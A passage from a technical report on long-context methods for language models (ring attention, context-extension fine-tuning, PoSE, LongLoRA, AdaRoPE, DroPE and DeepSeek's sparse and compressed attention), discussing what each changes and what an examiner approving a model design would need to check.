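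1. Each device takes 125,000 consecutive tokens and computes their queries, keys and values. The tokens keep their original positions, so RoPE rotates them exactly as it would on one device.
2. Each device computes blockwise attention between its queries and its own keys and values, which gives it a first m, d and o for every query.
3. While it computes, it sends a copy of those keys and values to the next device in the ring and receives a block from the previous one.
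4. It combines its queries with the new block, updates m, d and o, and passes the block on.
5. After eight rounds, each device has covered the whole text. It divides o by d and runs the rest of the layer on its own tokens.

Device 3 processes the blocks in the order 3, 2, 1, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, and each of the other devices has its own order. The merging rule gives the same result for all of these orders.

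At any moment, a device stores six blocks: its queries, the current keys and values, the incoming keys and values, and its output. Their size depends on the number of tokens per device, not the total, so twice as many devices can handle twice the text. Gathering all the keys and values on every device would lose this advantage. *SyclKittens* (2026), which implements both approaches on Intel GPUs, notes that gathering is slowed by slow links only once but requires the full set to fit on each device.

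The transfers cost no extra time if they finish before the computation does. For a block of c tokens and vectors of width d (here the width, not the running sum), one round takes about 4dc² arithmetic operations and transfers 4cd bytes. If a device performs F operations per second and the link carries B bytes per second, the transfer stays hidden when

4dc²/F ≥ 4cd/B, or c ≥ F/B

An A100, an NVIDIA GPU from 2020, performs up to 312 trillion operations per second. For computation to take at least as long as transfer, blocks need at least 1,040 tokens over a fast link of 300 gigabytes per second, and about 25,000 over a slower one of 12.5 gigabytes per second. Long texts meet this condition more easily because computation grows with the square of the block length and transfer only in proportion to it. But the condition doesn't always hold in practice. According to *MCF* (2026), a paper on running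 models with long inputs, transfers over slow links can noticeably delay the first token of an answer.

Liu, Zaharia and Abbeel measured the longest texts on which they could train models built like LLaMA. Their results for the 7B size, in tokens, were:

| Hardware | Ordinary attention | Blockwise, one text per device | Ring attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 A100s | 2,000 | 32,000 | 256,000 |
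| 32 A100s | 4,000 | 128,000 | 4.1 million |
| TPUv4-1024, a cluster of Google's AI chips | 4,000 | 16,000 | 8.2 million |

On the A100s, the gain over blockwise attention equals the number of GPUs. The longest text tested was 16.4 million tokens, with a 3B model, although the paper also claims lengths above 100 million. These figures measure what fits in memory during training, not whether a model can use a text that long. A LLaMA 7B trained only on texts of up to 2,048 tokens would still have to process angles outside its training range at 256,000 tokens, however many devices shared the work.

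The researchers also fine-tuned a 13B model on texts of up to 512,000 tokens, and it retrieved numbers from long documents with high accuracy. Their computing budget limited them to that length, although their hardware had enough memory for about 2 million tokens.

### What long-context training uses now

Ring attention is now one of several ways to divide a long text among devices. The main alternative, DeepSpeed-Ulysses, also from 2023, divides the attention calculation by head. Each device starts with a share of the tokens, as in ring attention. The devices then exchange data so that each has the whole text for a few heads. Each device computes ordinary blockwise attention for those heads and sends the results back. *Long-Context Attention Benchmark* (2025) points out that this exchange can't overlap with computation and that the number of heads limits how many devices can take part.

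Ring attention divides work unevenly among devices because tokens attend only to earlier text. The device with the first eighth of the text needs one block of keys, while the device with the last eighth needs all eight. Implementations usually balance the load by giving each device one piece from near the start of the text and one from near the end.

Many systems combine the two methods. *Untied Ulysses* (Ghadia, Abraham and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement that uses Ulysses among the GPUs within a server, where links are fast, and a ring between servers. The developers of *Motif 3* (2026), a language model trained on texts of up to 256,000 tokens, instead used ring attention in layers where tokens attend only to a short stretch of recent text, and Ulysses in layers with full attention, where the ring left some devices waiting for others.

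Ghadia and colleagues also introduced UPipe, which runs Ulysses on a few heads at a time and reuses the memory for the next few. They compared training speeds for Llama 3 8B on one server with eight of NVIDIA's newer H100 GPUs. The table gives the speeds in tokens per second per GPU. FPDT is an earlier method that moves pieces of the text in and out of the server's main memory.

| Method | 128,000 tokens | 1 million | 3 million | 5 million |
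| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ring attention | 2,065 | 459 | 160 | out of memory |
| Ulysses | 2,320 | 475 | 162 | out of memory |
| FPDT | 1,172 | 382 | 153 | failed |
| UPipe | 2,281 | 473 | 166 | 98 |

In 2023, a ring of eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes each could train a 7B model on sequences of 256,000 tokens. Three years later, a ring of eight GPUs with the same memory trained a slightly larger model on sequences of 3 million. Much of the gain probably came from other ways of saving memory, such as using 16-bit numbers and moving intermediate results to the server's main memory.

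Training on long texts still takes a lot of computation. At UPipe's speeds, a training pass over one text of 128,000 tokens takes about 7 seconds on the whole server. A pass over a text of 5 million tokens, which is 40 times as long, takes about 1.8 hours, or roughly 900 times as much time.

### Same formula, different rounding

Liu, Zaharia and Abbeel write that they use "the same model architecture as the original Transformer but reorganize the compute". Elsewhere in the paper they call their method an architecture, so the word alone wouldn't establish what an approval covers. The claim is correct for exact arithmetic, but computers round after every step, so reordering the steps can change the result. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but evaluates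 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

Blockwise attention changes the order of the sums and adds a rescaling step for each block. Golden and colleagues measured the effect by running ordinary attention and FlashAttention on the same random queries, keys and values. In BF16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits, FlashAttention's largest error relative to a high-precision calculation was about ten times that of ordinary attention. The gap widened with longer texts, which need more blocks and therefore more rescaling, and shrank with more precise number formats.

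The researchers also trained an image-generating model with each method. The weights drifted apart during training, but no faster than in two runs that started from different random weights. Developers normally treat such runs as equivalent. The researchers used differences in weights as a stand-in for differences in behaviour, which they didn't test.

Small numerical differences can alter what a language model writes. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models with fixed weights on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size (the number of requests processed together). The models always chose the most probable next token. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, a 7B reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups in BF16 and zero in FP32, a 32-bit format. In one case, "know"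 had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, while on another "have" was the more probable, at 46.65% to 46.64%. After such a switch, the two answers can diverge.

That experiment didn't involve ring attention, and the effect was much smaller on other tests, such as a set of 500 mathematics problems on which the same model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point. Still, the experiment shows that an approved model already gives different answers on ordinary hardware. Thinking Machines traces most of the variation in commercial services to batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the service at the time. A rule that treated every rounding difference as a new design would therefore require a new approval whenever traffic changed.

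Rounding can matter more during training. In *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 450-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens with FlashAttention-3 in BF16. Training looked normal for the first 25 billion tokens, but then the gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights, grew a thousandfold. The model's final perplexity was about 22% higher than that of an otherwise identical model whose attention used FP32.

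The researchers froze the failing model and recomputed the gradients of two attention layers in FP32, leaving the model's outputs exactly the same. Almost all of the excess disappeared. The problem came partly from a known rounding error in the softmax step and partly from a set of gradient values that should sum to zero but didn't after rounding. A corrected version of FlashAttention-3 that still used blocks matched the FP32 result, so working in blocks wasn't itself the cause. The corrected version took 4.7% more time per step. The study covers one small model, but a written design that specified only "softmax attention" would have matched both the failed run and the successful one.

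As the number format gets more precise, the outputs of blockwise, ring and ordinary attention converge. Sparse attention is an approximation that doesn't converge with them, because it leaves out token pairs. In *Motif 3*'s short-range layers, for instance, each token attends only to a window of 128 tokens, and greater precision wouldn't restore the others. Those layers run on ring attention, so a model can use ring attention without attending to its whole input. The term describes how devices share the work, and an examiner has to check separately which token pairs the model scores.

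### When cost was the limit

Switching a design to ring attention leaves its operations, constants and weights the same. The permitted input length might also look unchanged, since the attention formula never had a maximum. But in the 2023 experiments, ring attention raised the length on which eight A100s could train the 7B design from 2,000 tokens with ordinary attention to 256,000.

Suppose the examiner had tested the design only on short texts and approved it without a length limit because nobody could afford to run it on long ones. The approval would still apply to the design, but the reason for omitting a limit would no longer hold. The computation needed for very long texts is still expensive, but better hardware and software keep lowering the price, and the examiner controls neither. An approval meant only for short texts has to state the maximum length in tokens.

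## What does long-context fine-tuning change?

Long-context fine-tuning changes the model's weights but not its operations or the shapes of its components. In most large models it is a planned training stage with its own data, which often differ from the earlier data in content as well as length.

### The usual procedure

Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining, by far the largest, has the model predict the next token on trillions of tokens of fairly short text. Mid-training continues this on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. Post-training teaches the model to follow instructions through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Most safety training also happens at this stage.

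Developers usually extend the context window before post-training, but the order varies. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, Meta extended Llama 3.1 before mid-training and Alibaba extended Qwen 2.5 and Qwen3 after it. GLM 4.5's developers waited until after supervised fine-tuning.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) gives the full schedule for six open models. The largest, with about 375 billion weights, went through these stages before post-training:

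| Stage | Sequence length | RoPE base | Training tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 8,192 | 500,000 | 15.1 trillion |
| Mid-training 1 | 32,768 | 1 million | 1.09 trillion |
| Mid-training 2 | 131,072 | 10 million | 503 billion |
| Mid-training 3 and 4 | 524,288 | 10 million | 318 billion |

The NTK-aware formula gives a base of about 37 million for this 64-fold extension. The developers used 10 million, so rescaling alone doesn't keep every angle within its pretraining range. The slowest pair turned at most 1.4 degrees in pretraining but reaches 5 degrees at the end of the new window, so the model has to learn the extra range from long texts. Other developers chose quite different values. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) reports raising the base from 10,000 to 8 million for only a fourfold extension.

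K2-Horizon's training data changed along with its context lengths. Mid-training added long documents, more reasoning and code, and agent trajectories, which are records of a model using tools over many steps. The developers added the trajectories "as soon as context extension begins". Any improvement in the extended model might therefore come largely from the new data rather than the longer window.

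### Mixing long and short documents

Training on long documents tends to make a model worse at short tasks, so developers mix in short documents. In trial runs of 10 billion tokens for Olmo 3, a mix with 66% long documents lowered scores on a set of short tasks by 2.5 points. With 34% long documents, the drop was 0.8 points, and the developers adopted that proportion. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a corpus weighted much more heavily toward long text, with 75% of the text between 16,384 and 32,768 tokens long and the rest between 4,096 and 16,384.

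Developers pack short documents together to fill a long sequence, and they often block attention between the documents. A sequence of 65,536 tokens may then provide very little training on relationships between distant tokens. Olmo 3 7B trained on 50 billion tokens at that sequence length, but only about a quarter of them came from documents longer than 32,768 tokens, and the short documents in the mix averaged about 420 tokens.

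### How much training the extension takes

The table shows the extension's share of all training before post-training. That training totals roughly 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 and roughly 6 trillion for Olmo 3.

| Model | Window before and after | Extension tokens | Share of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 8K to 128K | 800 billion | about 5% |
| Qwen3 | 4K to 32K | "hundreds of billions" | roughly 0.6% to 2.5% |
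| Olmo 3 7B | 8K to 64K | 50 billion | 0.8% |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 8K to 512K | 1.9 trillion | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B with YaRN | 4K to 64K | 1.7 billion | 0.08% |

K2-Horizon's 11% covers all training after the first increase in length, including the general mid-training at 32K. Training at the full 512K made up 1.9%. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes extending the window from 8K to 128K in six steps. Meta moved to the next length only once scores on short tasks had recovered, which implies that lengthening the window lowered them at first.

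The Qwen3 row also shows that the 32,768-token window treated as native to Qwen3-8B in the rescaling experiments had itself been extended from 4,096 tokens. An approval that refers to "the native window" therefore has to specify the training stage.

The YaRN figure comes from the training set-up that Peng and colleagues report. They trained for 400 steps with 64 sequences of 65,536 tokens per step, or 1.68 billion tokens in total, compared with the two trillion Meta used to train Llama 2. Each token takes about twice as much computation at that length as at 4,096, so the share of computation is closer to 0.2%. The run took 256 GPU-hours on A100s, or 32 hours on one server with eight GPUs. The later version, with a window of 131,072 tokens, needed another 200 steps, for a total of 2.5 billion tokens. That is 0.13% of Llama 2's training tokens, slightly above the "less than ~0.1%" that Peng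 and colleagues give for their method.

The number of training tokens used for similar extensions can differ a hundredfold. Before Meta released Llama 3.1, *ChatQA 2* (2024) extended Llama 3 from 8K to 128K with 8 billion tokens and a RoPE base of 150 million. Meta used 800 billion tokens for the same increase. The two results may not be equally good, and *Olmo 3* reports that longer extension training improves scores on long tasks, most of all at the greatest lengths. But anyone with the weights and a modest budget can produce a working long-window version of a model that someone else designed and had approved.

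### Instruction training after the extension

When post-training follows the extension, most of it uses texts much shorter than the new window allows. Long-context examples made up 0.11% of the examples in Llama 3.1's supervised fine-tuning data, and about 5% of the tokens because they averaged about 38,000 tokens. The preference examples averaged about 1,000 tokens, well within the original window of 8,192.

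Instella-MoE, an open model with a 65,536-token window, followed a similar pattern. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (*Instella-MoE Technical Report*, 2026) removed conversations longer than 32,768 tokens from the supervised data, then used sequences of 16,384 tokens for preference training and answers of up to 16,384 tokens in reinforcement learning.

Later training can also weaken a model's ability to use its extended context. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) studied models that combine attention with layers that need less computation. Fine-tuning them on step-by-step reasoning made them worse at retrieving information from far back in a text, while ordinary instruction tuning mostly preserved that ability and often improved it. The paper attributes the decline to training that concentrates on short distances, because each reasoning step depends mainly on the steps just before it.

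If context extension is the last stage of training, as in GLM 4.5 or when a user fine-tunes a released chat model, it changes weights that safety training had already set. Nothing restores them unless the developer repeats the safety training.

### How far the weights move

Token counts measure the effort put into an extension, not how much the model changed. In *How Training Window Length Shapes Neural Language Model Weights*, Bugaud measured the effect of window length on weights directly. He used three architectures, a Transformer with 81 million weights and two smaller networks of other types, and trained each from scratch at ten window lengths, doubling from 128 to 65,536 tokens. He trained every model on 500 million tokens.

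Two models can be compared by treating all the weights of each as a single long vector and measuring the angle between the vectors. Identical models are 0 degrees apart, and two unrelated vectors of this size would be very close to 90 degrees apart. For windows of 2,048 tokens and longer, models whose windows differed by a factor of two were about 31.5 degrees apart when the number of training steps and the tokens per step were the same. A second series of Transformers, started from different random weights (another "seed"), gave nearly the same angle, but the direction of the change was unrelated between the two seeds.

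Part of the 31.5 degrees may reflect how easily training ends up in a different place after any change to the data, rather than the effect of a longer window. Within one seed, the change from one doubling pointed partly against the change from the next, with a cosine of about −0.45. If each model's weights differed from a common average purely at random, the cosine would be −0.5, because the two changes share the middle model. Bugaud also attributes most of this pattern to geometry. Comparing runs with the same window but a different data order would separate the two effects.

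Pairs of models with neighbouring window lengths scored 0.27 on a measure of how much their predictions differ, while pairs from different seeds scored 0.31. Doubling the window therefore changed predictions almost as much as retraining from different random weights.

Models trained on short windows failed badly on long ones without further training, and models trained on long windows also got considerably worse on short ones. A hundred steps of fine-tuning closed the gap, which agrees with the small amounts of fine-tuning that worked for YaRN and ChatQA 2. But the models here were tiny and trained separately for each length, so 31.5 degrees is not an estimate of how far a 375-billion-weight model moves when its developer extends it.

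### Training at one length to run at another

The sequence lengths in training records don't have to match the model's context window, so an examiner who uses them to detect an extension could be misled. Mi:dm 2.0 was trained on texts of up to about 65,000 tokens for a window of 32,768. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives a reason for training beyond the target length. A small model scored 0.38 on a retrieval test at 128K after training at that length, and 0.548 after training at 256K.

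PoSE goes in the opposite direction and trains for a long window on short sequences. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *PoSE*, leave gaps in the position numbers. To extend LLaMA 7B from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, for example, training might proceed as follows:

1. Take 2,048 tokens and split them at a random point, say after 800.
2. Give the first chunk positions 0 to 799, as usual.
3. Add a random skip of up to 6,144 to the positions of the second chunk. With a skip of 5,000, it gets positions 5,800 to 7,047.
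4. Apply position interpolation (or another rescaling) and train on the result as if it were a normal text.

Tokens in different chunks are now 5,001 to 7,047 positions apart, although the model processes only 2,048 tokens. Each example gets a new split and a new skip, so training eventually covers all distances up to 8,191. Within each chunk, the positions stay consecutive, as they were in pretraining. When Zhu and colleagues instead scattered positions at random across the whole range, perplexity on government reports more than doubled, even at 2,048 tokens.

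A thousand steps of PoSE used 131 million tokens, an eighth of what the same number of steps takes at the full length of 16,384 tokens. At that length, perplexity on the government reports was almost the same for both methods, at 4.60 with PoSE and 4.59 with full-length training. PoSE also produced models with a nominal window of 128K, but their results were weaker. The best of these models, which used YaRN, had a perplexity on books of 9.32 at 32K and 11.33 at 128K.

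LongLoRA, which Yukang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on long sequences but uses a different attention rule from the finished model. It divides the text into groups and computes attention only within each group. Four groups of 2,048 tokens need a quarter as many attention scores as one text of 8,192. In half of the attention heads, the groups shift by half their length so that information can pass from one group to the next. Zhu and colleagues describe this method as an approximation of full attention. After training, the developer switches full attention back on.

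LongLoRA also leaves most of the original weights unchanged. It uses an existing technique called LoRA, which learns two thin matrices for each matrix it adapts and adds their product to the original. If the thin matrices have width 8, LoRA learns about 65,000 numbers for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix instead of 16.8 million. A developer can keep these numbers in a separate small file, so the approved weights may still be present, bit for bit, in a model that behaves differently.

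An examiner needs the position settings and attention rule of the model that will actually run, because the training material for either method would be misleading. PoSE's records contain no sequence longer than the approved window, so an examiner relying on them would miss that the model is being prepared for sequences up to 64 times as long. LongLoRA's training code describes sparse attention, which would count as a change of operations, but the finished model uses the operations in the original design.

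### New abilities or a longer reach?

Results from short tests might carry over to some extent if the extension only lets a model do familiar things over a greater distance, but they are less useful to an examiner if it teaches new skills. The evidence for the first possibility comes mostly from simple tasks. One variant of PoSE used continuous passages of 2,048 tokens, so the training text contained no relationships between widely separated parts of a document. At 16,384 tokens, this variant's perplexity was 4.68, compared with 4.60 for the standard version. The model apparently needed exposure to large position numbers much more than examples of long-range connections. But perplexity depends heavily on nearby words, as the experiments with untrained rescaling showed.

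Models seem to need more training to combine information from many places in a text. Olmo 3's developers found that natural documents rarely give practice at this, so they added synthetic tasks to scientific papers. They divided each paper into sections of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, picked out its characteristic phrases and had an older model write questions about them. Some questions ask how often certain words occur in the section, while others ask for a summary, a quiz or a debate based on scattered passages. These papers made up 16% of the extension data, and adding the tasks improved results on RULER. However, RULER also includes counting tasks, and the developers used it to guide the recipe, so part of the gain may come from practice for the test.

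Models' scores before the extension also largely failed to predict how well they did on long texts afterwards in *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), which applied the same 10-billion-token extension to models that differed in small details of architecture.

Long-context training is named for the length of its training texts, but in some models it mainly improves predictions at short lengths. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) examines models in which some layers attend only to recent tokens and the others use no position encoding. These models could already handle 32K-token texts reasonably well before long-context training. The training sharply improved their predictions near the beginning of a text but barely improved those late in it, and this imbalance grew with model size.

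A small amount of training seems to be enough for a model to find and use a distant fact. The choice and amount of data matter more for tasks that combine many distant facts, and it is harder to argue that the trained model is only using an old ability at a longer range. Large recipes such as K2-Horizon's add agent trajectories at the same time, so their results can't show whether long-context training extends an old ability or adds a new one.

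### What the model loses on short tasks

The losses are often small, though they vary by task. After Peng and colleagues used YaRN to extend Llama 2 13B's context window 16-fold, its score on the MMLU exam fell from 55.8% to 52.8%, and after a 32-fold extension it was 51.9%. Its score on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible ending to a passage, barely changed, from 82.1% to 82.2%, so an examiner who reran only that test would have missed the drop on MMLU.

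The rescaling method affects accuracy even when the training is the same. Zhu and colleagues extended LLaMA 7B to 16,384 tokens using three rescaling methods, training each version on full-length sequences. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the original model scored 75.1%. The extended versions scored 71.0% with position interpolation, 73.9% with YaRN and 75.8% with the NTK-aware method.

The training data matter at least as much. *LongForge* (2026) compared datasets for teaching Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions on long inputs. The model averaged 59.9 on nine short tests after training on an existing dataset and 64.5 after training on one of the paper's own mixtures. A longer window may itself also hurt performance on short tasks. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) pretrained models with different window lengths and found that short-task performance rose with the window and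 then fell. The decline tended to begin once the training window was ten to a hundred times as long as the average test item.

Long-context training can cause a large loss in other abilities before the developer repairs it, as happened with Instella-MoE. The model trained on about 194 billion tokens at a context length of 65,536 tokens, in a mix that included general material meant to prevent forgetting. Its score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, still fell from 77.1 to 62.8, and its score on HumanEval+, a programming test, fell from 59.9 to 55.0. The developers then tried four mixtures for a second stage of about 20 billion tokens. A broad mixture of general text raised GSM8K only to 64.5. A mixture weighted towards mathematics and code raised GSM8K to 81.5 and HumanEval+ to 65.7, but lowered the average on RULER, a long-context test, from 83.9 to 79.4.

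Someone who compared the model only before and after the whole extension would see better scores on both short tests and miss the loss in between. The model recovered its mathematics because the developers retrained it, but they did no such retraining for skills that nobody measured. The retraining relied partly on synthetic problems in the style of GSM8K, so the final 81.5 may overstate how well the model handles other kinds of mathematics.

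## Which ways of lengthening the context replace part of the network?

Adding sparse attention to a trained model or removing its position encoding changes the model's operations, so either one alters the architecture even on a narrow definition. AdaRoPE is harder to classify because it keeps the rotation step but turns its constants into trained parameters. Some newer models use forms of attention that need less computation from the start of training, so an examiner has no earlier version to compare them with.

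### Training the rotation speeds

YaRN and similar methods give every attention head the same rotation speeds. *AdaRoPE* argues for separate speeds by estimating how many tokens each head effectively attends to. The estimate is 1 divided by the sum of the squared attention shares, so a head that spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens scores 100, and a head that attends to a single token scores 1. In Llama 3 8B, one head in the first layer scored a few hundred and rose with the length of the text, while a head in a late layer stayed between 1 and 2. Slower rotation helps a head that searches the whole text to cover a longer one, but it can make a head that tracks the previous token shift attention to a token further back.

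The method learns a number ξ for each pair j in each head h and sets the rotation speed to

θ_{j,h} = e^(ξ_{j,h})

It also multiplies the head's attention scores by

λ_h(n) = (1/τ_h) · [ln(1 + max(n, L)/L)]^(γ_h)

where n is the length of the text, L is the native window, and τ_h and γ_h are two more learned numbers. The multiplier is constant up to the native window. Beyond it, a positive γ makes the multiplier grow, which keeps the head focused as the number of tokens rises. With γ = 0.1, a typical value in models pretrained with AdaRoPE, it would be about 12% larger at 65,536 tokens than at 8,192.

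Llama 3 8B needs about 18,000 of these numbers, compared with eight billion weights. The researchers started from YaRN's speeds and trained only the new numbers, on 100 samples from a collection of books. The table compares the result with YaRN when the context is extended from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. The first column shows the average over seven short tests, and the others show RULER scores.

| Llama 3 8B | Short tests | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
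| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 64.8 | 82.4 | – | – | – |
| YaRN | 62.5 | 75.8 | 71.1 | 66.8 | 12.8 |
| AdaRoPE | 63.1 | 82.1 | 77.9 | 70.6 | 51.9 |

At the native length, AdaRoPE preserved almost all of Llama's RULER score, but the score of the smaller SmolLM2 1.7B fell from 48.5 to 30.1, compared with 24.7 for YaRN. Fine-tuning also narrows AdaRoPE's lead over YaRN. After LoRA fine-tuning on 600 million tokens, Llama scored 69.1 at 64K with AdaRoPE and 61.6 with YaRN.

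### Removing the position encoding

If every rotation speed were zero, queries and keys would stay unchanged and the model would have no position encoding. AdaRoPE's speeds can only approach zero, because e^ξ is always positive. In a method called DroPE, Gelberg and colleagues pretrain a model with RoPE, remove the rotation from every layer, and continue training briefly at the original sequence length.

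A model without RoPE can still work out the order of tokens from the mask that hides later tokens. If a head spreads its attention evenly, the first token gets a tenth of the attention at position 10 and a thousandth at position 1,000, so the head's output depends on position. Gelberg and colleagues cite a proof that the first layer can recover every position exactly.

Learning to do this from scratch is slow. At the start of training, all token vectors are nearly alike, so every head attends almost evenly. Gelberg and colleagues prove that without a position encoding, attention stays nearly even through all the layers, which limits the gradients that would train heads to favour particular positions. On a text that repeats one token, the gradients for the query and key weights are exactly zero. RoPE avoids the problem because distance affects the attention scores from the first training step.

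They tested when to remove RoPE on a model with about 500 million weights, trained for 16,000 steps. Its final perplexity was 23.77 with no position encoding at any stage, 22.42 when they removed RoPE halfway, 21.73 when they removed it after 14,000 steps, and 21.72 when they kept it. Removing RoPE late in training therefore barely raised perplexity at the original length.

They argue that rescaling distorts long-distance comparisons of content because it slows the slow pairs further to keep their angles within the range seen in training. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, YaRN with s = 2 barely changed the average attention of a head that works by position, but in a head that searches for content, it moved attention from some of the tokens around the target to others. DroPE has no angles to keep in range. However, the argument only covers extension without training on long texts, and K2-Horizon's developers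 used long texts to train their model on the new angles.

DroPE did well at finding a single hidden number. The table gives success rates for SmolLM-360M, which has a native window of 2,048 tokens.

| Method | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NTK-aware | 29.8% | 14.4% | 7.2% |
| YaRN | 48.3% | 25.6% | 12.2% |
| DroPE | 74.9% | 55.0% | 52.2% |

The model averaged 53.1 on six short tests before the change and 53.4 after it. After 20 billion tokens of recalibration, Llama 2 7B averaged 26.1 on three long-text tasks, compared with 21.9 for NTK-aware scaling and 19.1 for YaRN.

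These comparisons favour DroPE, because the DroPE version of SmolLM-360M was trained on another 30 to 120 billion tokens while the rescaled models had no further training. But DroPE also did better in the experiment with the 500-million-weight model, where every method used the same number of tokens, so extra training doesn't explain all of its advantage. At twice the training length, DroPE found the right one of four hidden numbers 41.6% of the time, compared with 19.4% for NTK-aware scaling and 0.5% for YaRN. On the full LongBench collection of long-text tasks, DroPE's lead over YaRN on SmolLM-360M was much smaller, at 13.8 to 13.1. Gelberg and colleagues call the extension "zero-shot", meaning that the model never trained on long texts, but they did use texts of the target length to tune the attention temperature.

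### Adding a selector to a trained model

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, added sparse attention to an existing model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, to reduce the computation needed for long inputs. The existing model already had a 128K window, and adding sparse attention did not change the window's length.

The new component, called a lightning indexer, scores every earlier token s for the current token t:

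I(t, s) = Σ_j w_j(t) · max(0, q_j(t)·k(s))

The indexer has its own small queries q_j and keys k, and it computes the weights w_j from the current token. The model runs ordinary softmax attention on only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and skips all others in that layer.

At position 131,072, the main attention reads one token in 64. The indexer scores every token, so the total work still grows with the square of the length. But the indexer needs much less compute than the main attention because it has few heads and can use 8-bit numbers.

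With 2,048 tokens or fewer, the selector keeps them all and the model performs full attention. A safety test with short prompts would therefore use the new weights without testing how the model behaves when the selector leaves tokens out.

DeepSeek trained the change in two stages, using data with the same mix as the earlier extension to 128K:

1. In the first stage, the model kept full attention and all the old weights stayed frozen. The indexer learned to match the main attention's shares, added up over all heads. This took 2.1 billion tokens.
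2. In the second stage, the selector took effect and all the weights trained for another 943.7 billion tokens. The main model learned from predicting the next token, while the indexer continued to learn only from the main attention's shares among the selected tokens.

The second stage used more tokens than the 800 billion that Meta spent on extending Llama 3.1. Post-training followed, also with sparse attention.

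*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports no substantial loss on short or long tasks. An experimental version, V3.2-Exp, had the same post-training as V3.1-Terminus, and the two had similar ratings on ChatbotArena, where people vote between models' answers. V3.2-Exp scored four points higher on AA-LCR, an independent long-context test, and did better on a test of story comprehension. These results show that the finished model is about as good as the old one, but they don't isolate the effect of sparse attention, because a full-attention model trained on the same 944 billion extra tokens might have improved more.

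DeepSeek measured the costs of its own service on H800 GPUs, at a rental price of $2 an hour, and found a significant speed-up on long inputs. On short inputs, its software computes full attention and masks out the tokens that the indexer rejected, because this is more efficient. An examiner would therefore have to recognise two implementations of the same operation as equivalent.

*LatentIndex* (2026) uses a similar two-stage procedure on an older model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite. It describes the sparse stage as "retaining the main-attention architecture", while *DeepSeek-V3.2* calls adding sparse attention an architectural modification. If an approval covered "the architecture", readers could reach opposite conclusions about nearly the same change, depending on which description they followed.

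### Compressing the text for million-token inputs

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models with million-token windows, V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. DeepSeek trained each as a new model on more than 32 trillion tokens. Both models alternate between two kinds of attention, each of which merges the stored keys and values of several tokens into one entry.

Compressed sparse attention merges small blocks of tokens into entries, and an indexer selects some of those entries. Heavily compressed attention merges much larger blocks and attends to every entry. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), V4-Flash has 21 compressed sparse layers that select 512 entries and 20 heavily compressed layers that merge every 128 tokens into one entry. At a million tokens, a heavily compressed layer attends to about 7,800 entries. Each entry is a learned weighted average, so the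 layer can't attend to one distant token separately from the others in its block.

A token also can't attend to the merged entry for its own block, because that entry may include later text. Every compressed layer therefore adds a sliding window that lets each token attend to the most recent tokens in uncompressed form.

The models depart from the original attention formula in other ways too. Each entry serves as both key and value, so RoPE rotates the values as well, and the model has to rotate the output back. RoPE rotates only the last 64 numbers of each vector. Each head also adds a learned amount to the softmax denominator, so the attention shares can sum to less than one.

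DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the KV cache that V3.2 needs. For V4-Flash, the estimates are 10% and 7%.

A later model, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), merges and reuses even more. Some of its 40 layers reuse the cached entries of earlier layers, and sometimes their selections too. Its main cache, which covers the whole text, takes up 890 bytes per token. LLaMA 7B's cache, stored in 16-bit numbers, takes up about 524,000 bytes per token, or 590 times as much. Lengthening the context from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the new model's computation per generated token by only a quarter. DeepSeek trained it with sparse attention from the beginning, at a sequence length of 64K, without the full-attention stage that V3.2 had needed.

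### Other layers built for length

A sliding window can also be a layer's only form of attention, as in Motif 3's short-range layers and the first two layers of V4.1-Flash. Information can still travel further than one window because each layer can pass it on by up to a window's length, but *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* cites evidence that the actual reach is much shorter than the sum of the windows.

Another design, RNoPE-SWA, combines sliding-window layers that use RoPE with full-attention layers that have no position encoding. The RoPE layers never handle a distance longer than their window, and the full-attention layers have no angles that could go out of range. In the 500-million-weight experiment by Gelberg and colleagues, it found the right hidden number only 25.6% of the time at twice the training length, even though this design should extend well. A model with no position encoding in any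 layer found it 36.2% of the time.

Leaving out the position encoding everywhere lowers performance on short texts. *AdaRoPE* compares five position methods in four small models trained from scratch. In all four, the version without any encoding had the lowest average score on short-text tests. For example, it scored 55.3 in a model with 1.3 billion weights, compared with 56.7 for RoPE.

Linear attention changes the formula itself. Softmax attention weights a value by e^(q·k), which requires a separate calculation for every query and key. Linear attention replaces this with φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is a function with positive outputs. The output for a query is then

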